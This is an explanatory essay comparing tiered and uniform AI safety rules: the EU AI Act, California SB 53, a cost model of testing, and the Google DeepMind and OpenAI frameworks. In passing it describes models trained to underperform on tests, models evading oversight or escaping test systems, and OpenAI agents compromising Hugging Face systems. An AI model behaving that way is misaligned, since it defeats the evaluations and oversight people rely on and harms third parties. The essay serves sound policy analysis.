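# Tiered and uniform risk rules in AI safety policy

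## What risk tiers and uniform protections are

A risk tier is a category of systems, uses or materials that carries a fixed set of requirements. Companies and lawmakers use tiers to decide how much testing, security and oversight an AI system needs, with a great deal required in the highest tier and little or nothing in the lowest. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines tiers as categories of expected harm, each with responses chosen in advance. The alternative is uniform protection, a requirement that applies to everything in scope, whatever its assessed risk. Seat belt rules are a familiar example, since they apply to careful and reckless drivers alike.

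Three tier schemes matter most here. The safety frameworks of AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sort models by the dangerous things they can do. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by their use and has a separate scale for the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on. Biosafety levels, which inspired some of the AI schemes, sort laboratory work with microbes by the containment it needs.

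### The five parts of a tier scheme

Every tier scheme has something it sorts, a measured proxy for risk, thresholds between tiers, duties for each tier, and a person or body that assigns the tier and can change it. Larch, an invented example, is a language model that a recruitment agency uses to rank job applicants. Its developer, a company with yearly revenue of $60 million, trained it with 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations.

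A rule-maker could sort Larch itself, its use, its developer, or the data that went into it. That choice determines much of the outcome before anyone measures anything. The AI Act lists ranking job applicants as a high-risk use, but the same model would face almost no duties if it recommended films. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sorts both models and developers, and puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Larch's developer has far less revenue than that. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for data about pathogens, ranked by how much the data would probably help a model gain dangerous biological abilities. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.

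Nobody can measure risk directly, so every scheme measures something else, such as training compute or a model's capabilities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can forecast it before training starts, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A model evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers might measure how much better volunteers plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help than with an internet search. The result is a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better tools or prompting may later improve its performance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and place it one step further from risk than capability. They would use it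 only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

The threshold turns the measurement into a category. One threshold makes two tiers, and each additional threshold adds another. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Larch, at 4 × 10^25, is at four times the European threshold but less than half the Californian one, so the same model falls into different tiers in the two places.

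So its developer has extra duties in Europe (evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model against theft) and none under SB 53. A regulator can impose duties by naming the safeguards for each tier and requiring them regardless of cost. Or it can set an acceptable level of risk and let the company choose how to meet it, which Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget. In their hypothetical example, a new refusal technique costs $500,000 and makes it 10% harder to get dangerous help from a model, and a company would weigh it against other safeguards. A risk budget gives companies more room to invent safeguards, but it depends on someone measuring effects like that 10% properly. Caputo and colleagues think named safeguards might suit a period when the science of safeguards is young and regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

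Larch's developer would itself count the operations that determine the model's tier. In the EU, the European Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter class, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users. Suppose that a year later the developer uses another 7 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model. SB 53 counts later training together with the original run, so the total comes to 1.1 × 10^26 and Larch becomes a frontier model in California. The developer must now publish a short transparency report when it releases the new version, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Because its revenue is modest, it still does not have to publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk.

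A model may need a new tier even if it hasn't changed. Caputo and colleagues give the examples of a skilled, hostile group appearing and somebody discovering a new jailbreak, which is a way to get round a model's refusals. They want developers to assign a system to a tier before, during and after training, and again after release. They also say that governments and public debate should determine how much risk society accepts, although in mid-2025 companies mostly made that decision.

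### Hazard, risk and capability

People who write about AI policy often use "risk" loosely, which matters once a scheme sorts by risk. A hazard is something that could go wrong. For example, Larch might rank older applicants below equally good younger ones, or explain to a poisoner how to make a toxin. A capability is something the model can do, such as correctly explaining how to make the toxin. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The AI Act defines it the same way, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows.

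In its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people gives an expected 0.1 deaths a year. So does a 1-in-10 yearly chance of an accident that kills one person. Most people would not regard these as the same danger, and regulators who set limits on fatalities usually look at several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of a single expected number of deaths.

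Some industries have tiers by risk in this strict sense. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Many industries require operators to reduce risks between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable, which typically means until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. AI has nothing comparable yet. The AI Act's categories are not risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues' definition, because their boundaries are not set in terms of likelihood and severity. Listing recruitment software for strict duties is closer to sorting by hazard, because unfair rejections are possible and the list applies before anyone has estimated how often they happen.

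Companies mostly sort models by capability because they can test it. The same capability can carry very different risks, depending on how many people want to misuse it, how able they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds tended to consider whether a model could cause large-scale harm but not how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. A threshold can also be too lenient, because capability tests may miss a model that is strong in one dangerous area but weak in related ones, and they do not show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state how much risk it would accept, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to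 be the sole basis for decisions.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous about who bears it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under ISO 31000, a company can truthfully call a product "low risk" if it endangers other people but doesn't affect the company's own objectives, so safety tiers only make sense with the Guide 51 definition.

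### Uniform protection and the common floor

A uniform protection needs a defined scope, but it needs no proxy for risk and no threshold between tiers. Since 2 August 2026, for instance, the AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists this duty among the Act's transparency rules. The duty applies to a customer service chatbot regardless of how capable it is.

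Most real rules combine the two approaches, with uniform protections for all and further requirements for the higher tiers. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk have other duties "in addition to" these. The shared duties are not fully uniform, since free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless they pose systemic risk.

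SB 53 works the same way one level up. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report, report critical incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework and summarise their risk assessments. These duties begin at 10^26 operations, and developers below that threshold have none under the law. Whether a rule counts as uniform or tiered can therefore depend on which developers are being compared. Incident reporting is a uniform duty among the companies SB 53 covers, but the whole law is an upper tier if the comparison includes developers below the threshold.

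### The case for tiers

Supporters of tiers first argue that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. Safeguards cost money and hinder ordinary uses of AI, so it makes sense to concentrate them where harm would be most likely or most severe. For example, making the developer of a spam filter pay for a biological weapons evaluation would protect no one. *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts the vast majority of AI applications, including spam filters, product suggestions and computer games, in the class without particular risks.

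Caputo and colleagues add that drawing tiers in advance makes a company commit to what it would regard as unacceptable before it knows which of its products will reach that level. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about risk thresholds, since a company with a finished model waiting for release has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is tolerable after all. They also recognize that a company whose limit is fixed in advance may instead report a lower risk estimate.

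The Oxford memo's other theme is public clarity. Outsiders can see from the tiers how much risk they are being asked to live with and what the developer is doing about it. Caputo and colleagues would therefore like tiers to become more standard across companies. Society bears the combined risk from all of them, and it can't add up that risk if each company calculates its figures differently.

These arguments are good, but they fit the tiers the memo recommends better than existing tiers. Caputo and colleagues want quantitative estimates of harm where possible, and detailed scenarios where not. The public can learn from a tier based on a capability test that a model can do something alarming, but not how likely harm is. Caputo and colleagues also acknowledge measurement error and propose safety buffers, which are margins that keep a borderline system from slipping into a lower tier. The buffers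 would be wider where measurements are poor, and wider still in the upper tiers. They sacrifice some proportionality for safety, since some systems will face stricter requirements than they need.

### The case for uniform rules

The case for uniform rules starts from the person affected. An applicant whom Larch ranks unfairly has the same claim to fair treatment as one whom a bigger and more closely watched model ranks unfairly, even though Larch is in a low tier. In the 2023 law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski explains why regulation by risk tends to overlook her. Risk analysis looks at populations and averages out differences between individuals, often by using the average adult white man as the standard. It can also dismiss even an immense harm to one person when the collective benefit is large.

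Kaminski calls such problems the "policy baggage" of risk regulation. Risk regulation works best on harms that regulators can count, and they find it easier to set a safe level for a toxic chemical than to make a developer ensure that a system is fair. It can also present political choices as technical ones. In her example from food safety, regulators had only animal studies of carcinogens, so they settled on a factor of one hundred to convert the results to humans. That factor was a policy decision, and so is the 10^25 threshold. Risk regulation usually aims to fix a technology so that people can use it, and regulators seldom consider whether people should use it at all. When risk regulation fails, it often leaves injured people without compensation.

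This critique only partly supports uniform protection. Kaminski criticizes risk regulation in general, and requiring every developer to carry out a risk assessment would bring most of the same problems. She also accepts that risk regulation may fit AI well enough in many ways. Her critique most strongly supports uniform rights, such as a right to contest an automated decision, and rules that forbid a product until its maker has shown that it is safe, as American law does with new medicines. It is less relevant to whether every model needs the same security against theft.

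The remaining arguments for uniform rules are practical. Without tiers, nobody can put a system in the wrong one or gain by arguing about where it belongs. A uniform rule is also simpler to follow and check. California's legislators evidently recognized that classifying systems is difficult. AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with a preference for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Somebody still has to decide what a uniform rule covers, but they have to justify only one boundary instead of several.

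The weakness of a uniform protection is that it is hard to set high, because a duty that binds everyone has to be bearable for the smallest and most harmless party it covers. The AI Act's literacy duty is a small example. It covers providers and deployers of AI systems generally, and the version in force since July 2026 requires them to take measures supporting AI literacy among their staff. Lewis Silkin describes this version as a relaxation of the stricter original.

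## When sorting by risk costs less than protecting everything

A modest duty for everyone can prevent more harm than a strict duty for a few if regulators often choose the wrong targets for the strict duty. This depends on how much the safeguard costs, how much harm it prevents and how well a test separates dangerous systems from safe ones. Hospitals face the same choice when they decide whether to test patients for resistant bacteria and treat only the carriers, or to treat everyone. The cost model below uses invented numbers for illustration, not estimates for real AI systems.

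### A small cost model

Suppose a regulator oversees many AI systems, a share p of which are dangerous. Each dangerous system does harm H if it has no safeguard, and the others do none. A safeguard costs c per system and removes a share e of the harm. The regulator can require it for every system, or test every system and require it only for those the test flags. Testing costs k per system, catches a share s of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones.

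The average cost per system, counting both spending and the harm that remains, is then:

no protection: pH

uniform protection: c + pH(1 − e)

tiers: k + c[ps + (1 − p)f] + pH(1 − es)

The cost of tiers has three parts: the test, the safeguard for every flagged system, and the remaining harm. Cancelling the terms that tiers and uniform protection share leaves a simple condition. Tiers cost less when

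k + pHe(1 − s) < c[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The left side is the cost of the test plus the harm that the safeguard would have prevented in dangerous systems the test missed. The right side is the cost saved by not applying the safeguard to systems the test cleared. Most of those systems are safe, but a few are the dangerous ones it missed.

Now suppose 2% of systems are dangerous (p = 0.02), with H = 1000, e = 0.9, c = 5, k = 0.5 and f = 0.1.

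| Policy | Testing | Safeguards | Remaining harm | Total per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Uniform protection | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Tiers, test catches 90% | 0.5 | 0.58 | 3.8 | 4.88 |
| Tiers, test catches 70% | 0.5 | 0.56 | 7.4 | 8.46 |

With the better test, tiers are about 30% cheaper than uniform protection. With the worse one, they are about 20% more expensive, though still far better than doing nothing. The two policies cost the same when the test catches about 78% of dangerous systems. A test that would normally catch 90% falls to that level if about 13% of the systems it would have caught evade it, for instance because their developers trained them to do badly on the test, and tiers then lose their cost advantage.

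In practice, s is hard to know. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out further testing showing that a model exceeded a capability threshold.

In this example, a missed dangerous system costs 895 (900 of preventable harm, less the 5 saved on the safeguard), while a false alarm costs 5, so one miss costs as much as 179 false alarms. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous systems could wrongly flag more than half of the safe ones, and sorting by risk would still cost less than protecting everything. A regulator with these costs should therefore set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between false alarms and misses as one of three value judgements behind any acceptable level of risk, along with how to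 weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count.

If H is ten times larger and everything else stays the same, the test has to catch about 98% of the dangerous systems before tiers are worthwhile. More severe harm favours protecting everything because each dangerous system the test misses does more damage. Tiers do better when the safeguard is expensive or dangerous systems are rare. At c = 50, uniform protection costs 52 per system, which is worse than doing nothing, while tiers cost 13.5 even with the 70% test.

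Uniform protection is better than no protection only if c is less than pHe, which is 18 in the original example. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann defends the Act's lowest tier on the grounds that the costs of regulating it would far outweigh any benefit. That is a convincing argument against a safeguard as expensive as a full conformity assessment, but it doesn't rule out a cheap one.

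A common floor with tiers above it may do better than either tiers alone or full protection for everyone. Suppose every system must have a basic safeguard that costs 1 and removes half the harm, and flagged systems must have the full version, which costs 4 more. The total is 4.76 with the 90% test, slightly less than tiers alone. With the 70% test it is 6.35, compared with 8.46 for tiers alone and 7 for full protection for everyone. The floor limits the damage from risky systems that the test misses, though this result depends on the basic safeguard removing so much harm at such a low cost.

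### Where to look when checks are scarce

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator tests every system. Often it can examine only some of them closely, and then tiers affect which ones inspectors choose. William Press showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009) that, under repeated random checks, checking in proportion to suspicion does no better than checking everyone evenly. Proportional checking means that a system twice as likely to be dangerous gets twice as many checks. Press was writing about airport screening and racial profiling, but the mathematics applies to any search for a rare offender.

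Suppose exactly one of N systems is dangerous, and let w_i be the probability that it is system i. Each check picks a system at random, choosing system i with probability q_i. If system i is the dangerous one, inspectors need 1/q_i checks on average to reach it. Averaging over all the systems gives

expected checks = Σ w_i / q_i

With even checking, every q_i is 1/N and the sum is N. With checking in proportion to suspicion, q_i equals w_i, so each of the N terms is 1 and the sum is again N. Graduate Descent's blog post *Sqrt-biased sampling* shows that the sum is smallest when q_i is proportional to the square root of w_i, which reduces the expected number of checks to (Σ √w_i)².

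Suppose one of 100 systems is dangerous, and there is a 50% chance that it is among 10 suspects. Each suspect then has a 5% chance of being the dangerous system, and each of the other 90 has a chance of about 0.56%. A suspect is nine times as likely to be dangerous as any other system, so the square-root rule gives it three times as many checks.

| Rule | Expected checks if a suspect is dangerous | Expected checks if one of the other 90 is dangerous | Overall average |
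|---|---|---|---|
| Random, even | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random, in proportion to suspicion | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| Random, by square root of suspicion | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Each system once, in random order | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Each system once, most suspicious first | 5.5 | 55.5 | 30.5 |

Inspectors who check systems in proportion to suspicion quickly find the dangerous one if it is among the ten suspected systems. But half the time it is not, and they keep rechecking those ten even though all are harmless.

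The last two rows show how much depends on Press's assumptions. He assumes that there is exactly one offender, that the probabilities are exactly right, and that inspectors keep no records and may pick the same system again. In the basic version, a check always recognises the offender. The search continues until it succeeds, and the aim is to keep the average number of checks low. If inspectors keep records, they do best to start with the most suspicious system and work down the list. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) show this in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, a more careful treatment of sixteen versions of the problem. They also assume the probabilities are known without error, but note that this will often be untrue in practice.

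Press also considers checks that can miss the offender. The best rule then checks each system in proportion to the square root of the ratio of suspicion to the chance that a check succeeds, so systems whose danger is hard to detect get extra checks. In his calculations, unreliable checks bring the square-root rule closer to the best possible search that keeps records, because even that search must recheck some systems.

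In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, Meng (2012) objects to the aim of minimising the average number of checks until somebody catches the bomber. An airport has one chance to stop him, so it should minimise the probability that he gets through. In Meng's example there are 880 passengers and enough staff to search 220 of them. Searching the 220 most suspicious lets the bomber escape 15% of the time, compared with about 34% under the square-root rule and 75% under even checking. As the number of repeated searches grows, the best rule approaches even checking, although it always keeps some advantage if the probabilities assigned to passengers are right. Even checking has the practical advantage of not requiring those probabilities.

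AI oversight has features of both problems. A regulator can keep records, so it should normally start with the most suspicious systems. But a clean result goes out of date when the developer changes the system, and the search then becomes more like Press's. Releasing a dangerous model's weights is closer to Meng's airport, because nobody can recall the copies.

No version of the problem justifies permanently exempting the low tier from all checks. Hoogstrate and Klaassen exclude such rules from their study because a search that skips some systems may never end. In the example above, inspectors who checked only the ten suspects would fail half the time.

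### Putting numbers on AI risk

The cost model needs values for harm, the chance of harm and the effect of safeguards, but capability thresholds supply none of these. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that a company relying on such thresholds can't justify a claim that its safeguards are sufficient. The wording of thresholds can also be too vague to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons, which identifies a real concern but sets no number.

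Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself, so a company cannot end up guarding against a harmless capability. Risk thresholds also let a company measure different dangers in the same unit. Capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may correspond to very different levels of risk, and the company would then spend too much on one danger and too little on the other. Estimating both risks in expected deaths or dollars would reveal the mismatch. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would do this without a fixed limit, but a limit makes the estimates harder to ignore.

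Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates unreliable partly because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. Agreeing on how much risk to accept would be difficult even with good estimates. They cite a survey of established industries in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

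*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a limit could work. A developer first states a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then uses risk modelling to turn the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. If the model scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a certain level of measured effectiveness. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) determine the third. Campos and colleagues reported in early 2025 that no AI developer explicitly set its tolerance this way.

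In the cost model, stricter duties in the top tier can't make up for a test that misses too many dangerous systems. Suppose the regulator tolerates remaining harm of at most 3 per system. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous systems, the safeguard has to remove about 94% of the harm from those it reaches. If the test catches 70%, even a perfect safeguard leaves harm of 6 per system, all of it from systems in the lower tier.

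The most developed attempts to quantify risk concern cyberattacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected yearly harm as the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. They subtract the harm expected without AI and adjust for how widely the developer makes the model available. Their evidence on capability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the earlier models they list did so.

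The estimate starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year and compares the added harm with $1 billion, a figure from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. To stay below $1 billion, the developer of a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year.

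That figure is much less certain than it looks, because the number of attacks, the success rates and the effect of restricted access are Anterola and colleagues' illustrative assumptions. The $500 billion for cybercrime damage could plausibly be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Their finding that damage from public access would exceed $1 billion holds across that range, but the 1.5% does not. SB 53 also applies its $1 billion to a single incident, not to a year's total. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to give a number. The trigger they propose for stronger cyber safeguards is still a capability threshold, which a model passes if its success rate at completing the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget is above zero. They say this trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

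### What the cost model leaves out

The cost model treats H as known, but Murray and colleagues' work suggests it may be among the hardest values to estimate. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack and asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change one of them, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Language models playing experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans. The results indicated that the AI systems of the time increased risk in seven of the nine cases, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

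Uncertainty about H can change which policy is better. Suppose H is 100 with a probability of 90% and 9,100 with a probability of 10%. The mean is still 1,000, so with the 90% test tiers still cost 4.88 on average and uniform protection 7. Tiers cost less than uniform protection if H is 100 (1.46 against 5.2), but more if H is 9,100 (35.66 against 23.2). A regulator who cares only about the average should therefore choose tiers, while one who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome should protect everything. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a way to report this information, using a family of curves that show the probability of each level of harm and the level of confidence in the estimates.

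Risks can also add up across systems. If 10,000 systems each carry a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a disaster, each may look acceptable, but together they carry a yearly chance of about 1%. AI has no combined limit like the one for American rocket launches. Launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, but the regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, as Koessler and colleagues report.

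Many company frameworks instead assess how much danger a new model adds to what existing AI makes possible. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risk, since each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

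Finally, in the cost model, the safeguard has the same price and effect however many systems use it. Some safeguards get cheaper with wider use, because developers can share a filter or a monitoring service and pay for its development once. If universal use reduced c from 5 to 2, uniform protection would cost 4 per system, less than tiers with the 90% test, assuming that c stayed at 5 under tiers. Wide use may also make a safeguard more effective. If one model refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can try another, and Anterola and colleagues note that a company's own safety measures work less well if its competitors don't adopt comparable ones.

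## How AI companies sort models by capability

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three built their frameworks from what Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining the latest rewrite of its framework, calls "if-then" commitments, which say that if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, the company should strengthen its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists other features that such policies share: conditions for halting development, schedules for testing, and tests designed not to underestimate a model's capabilities. The companies differ in where they set their thresholds and in how much they must do once a model passes one.

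### Google DeepMind's scheme, step by step

Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). Google starts with threat models, which describe how a model could lead to serious harm, in four areas. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The fourth combines machine learning research with misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. Here Google is concerned that a model might speed up AI research until society can no longer manage the risks, or might undermine human control.

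For each area, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. It calls that minimum a Critical Capability Level (CCL). For instance, a model reaches the cyber CCL when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars. It has five CCLs, one for each kind of misuse and two for AI research.

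Version 3.1 added a lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google has set two so far. One covers CBRN weapons. The other covers "stealth and situational awareness", and a model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Under that wording, a model can reach the level even if Google is unsure whether it would undermine control. Google has no TCL for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it may add more TCLs.

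Testers assess models with early warning evaluations, which are built around the specific threat scenarios. They give the model extra tools and computing time, because users will do the same after release. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model at the cyber CCL would complete 80% of the tasks in a test, and that scores rise by about 15 points between full assessments. Google would then set the alert threshold at 65%, because a model with that score could be followed by one that passes the CCL before the next assessment. If scores rose by 25 points instead, Google would have to lower the threshold to 55% or test more often.

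Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff judge this from evidence such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may run a lighter version of the early warning tests. Google may also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if it would accept the risk of that release even from a model that had reached a threshold. For AI research, Google can also use its own rate of progress as evidence, because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to speed up research with Google's models.

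When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, internal experts, and external ones if needed, estimate how far it is from the critical capability level (CCL) and how much risk it poses. Google then draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the experts conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. A test score therefore does not settle the tier by itself. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

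Before deciding on release, Google does another assessment, of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For a model at a CCL, staff must add a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. The "appropriate governance function", whose members Google does not identify, then decides whether to release the model. They may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model and how often people have tried similar misuse. For misuse, they may also consider what other public models can do. If a competitor's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk and is easier to approve.

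Google's deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying who the users are. Its security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without restrictions. For security, Google uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. It recommends a reinforced level 2 for the three misuse CCLs, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate AI research. Google openly weighs security against innovation in choosing these levels. A state might well want to steal a model at the cyber CCL, but Google expects automated defences to limit the damage and concludes that stronger security would slow innovation too much. Google recommends these levels to the whole industry, but it can accept less for its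 own model if the security matches that of similar models elsewhere, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google regards any model that reaches no CCL or TCL as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This holds only if the threat models cover the important dangers and the tests find the capabilities they look for. A dangerous model that the tests miss counts as a missed system in the cost model above. Google says it uses some of the same safeguards on other models. The TCLs also reduce the problem for CBRN weapons and misalignment, because a model somewhat short of a CCL may now need a risk assessment. There is no TCL for cyber, although a model just short of the cyber CCL may have set off an alert.

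### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's original framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said the two lower levels had played no operational part in its work, which is a reasonable ground for dropping them. As a result, every model below High is now in one unnamed class.

OpenAI is stricter than Google about which dangers get thresholds. The capability must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Testers must be able to measure the capability. The harm must have been impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.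 Persuasion was in the original framework but did not meet the new criteria, so OpenAI now handles it through usage rules and investigations. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers, which cover harmful manipulation.

A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous weapon. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

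A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

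OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. Testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It then judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation.

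OpenAI's CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. This person also appoints the advisory group and can act without it, but the board can reverse a decision. In August 2026, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still has the preparedness team that does the work below this level. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, while OpenAI says that the team remains.

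A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, along with security controls during development. A Critical model must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This is the main practical difference between the levels, and it makes sense for dangers that don't depend on customers using the model, such as the model escaping its test systems. The requirements vary by area. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only security controls, while one rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI committed to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

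*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, finds the new structure more sensible than the original and welcomes the attention to misalignment inside the company. It also objects that OpenAI mostly doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That objection is fair, because two people could accept all of OpenAI's lengthy descriptions of possible safeguards and still disagree about whether a given set "sufficiently" minimises the risk.

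OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. Earlier, after its agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, it had paused some training for two weeks. The new monitoring used extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

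On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a small group of testers would at first have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

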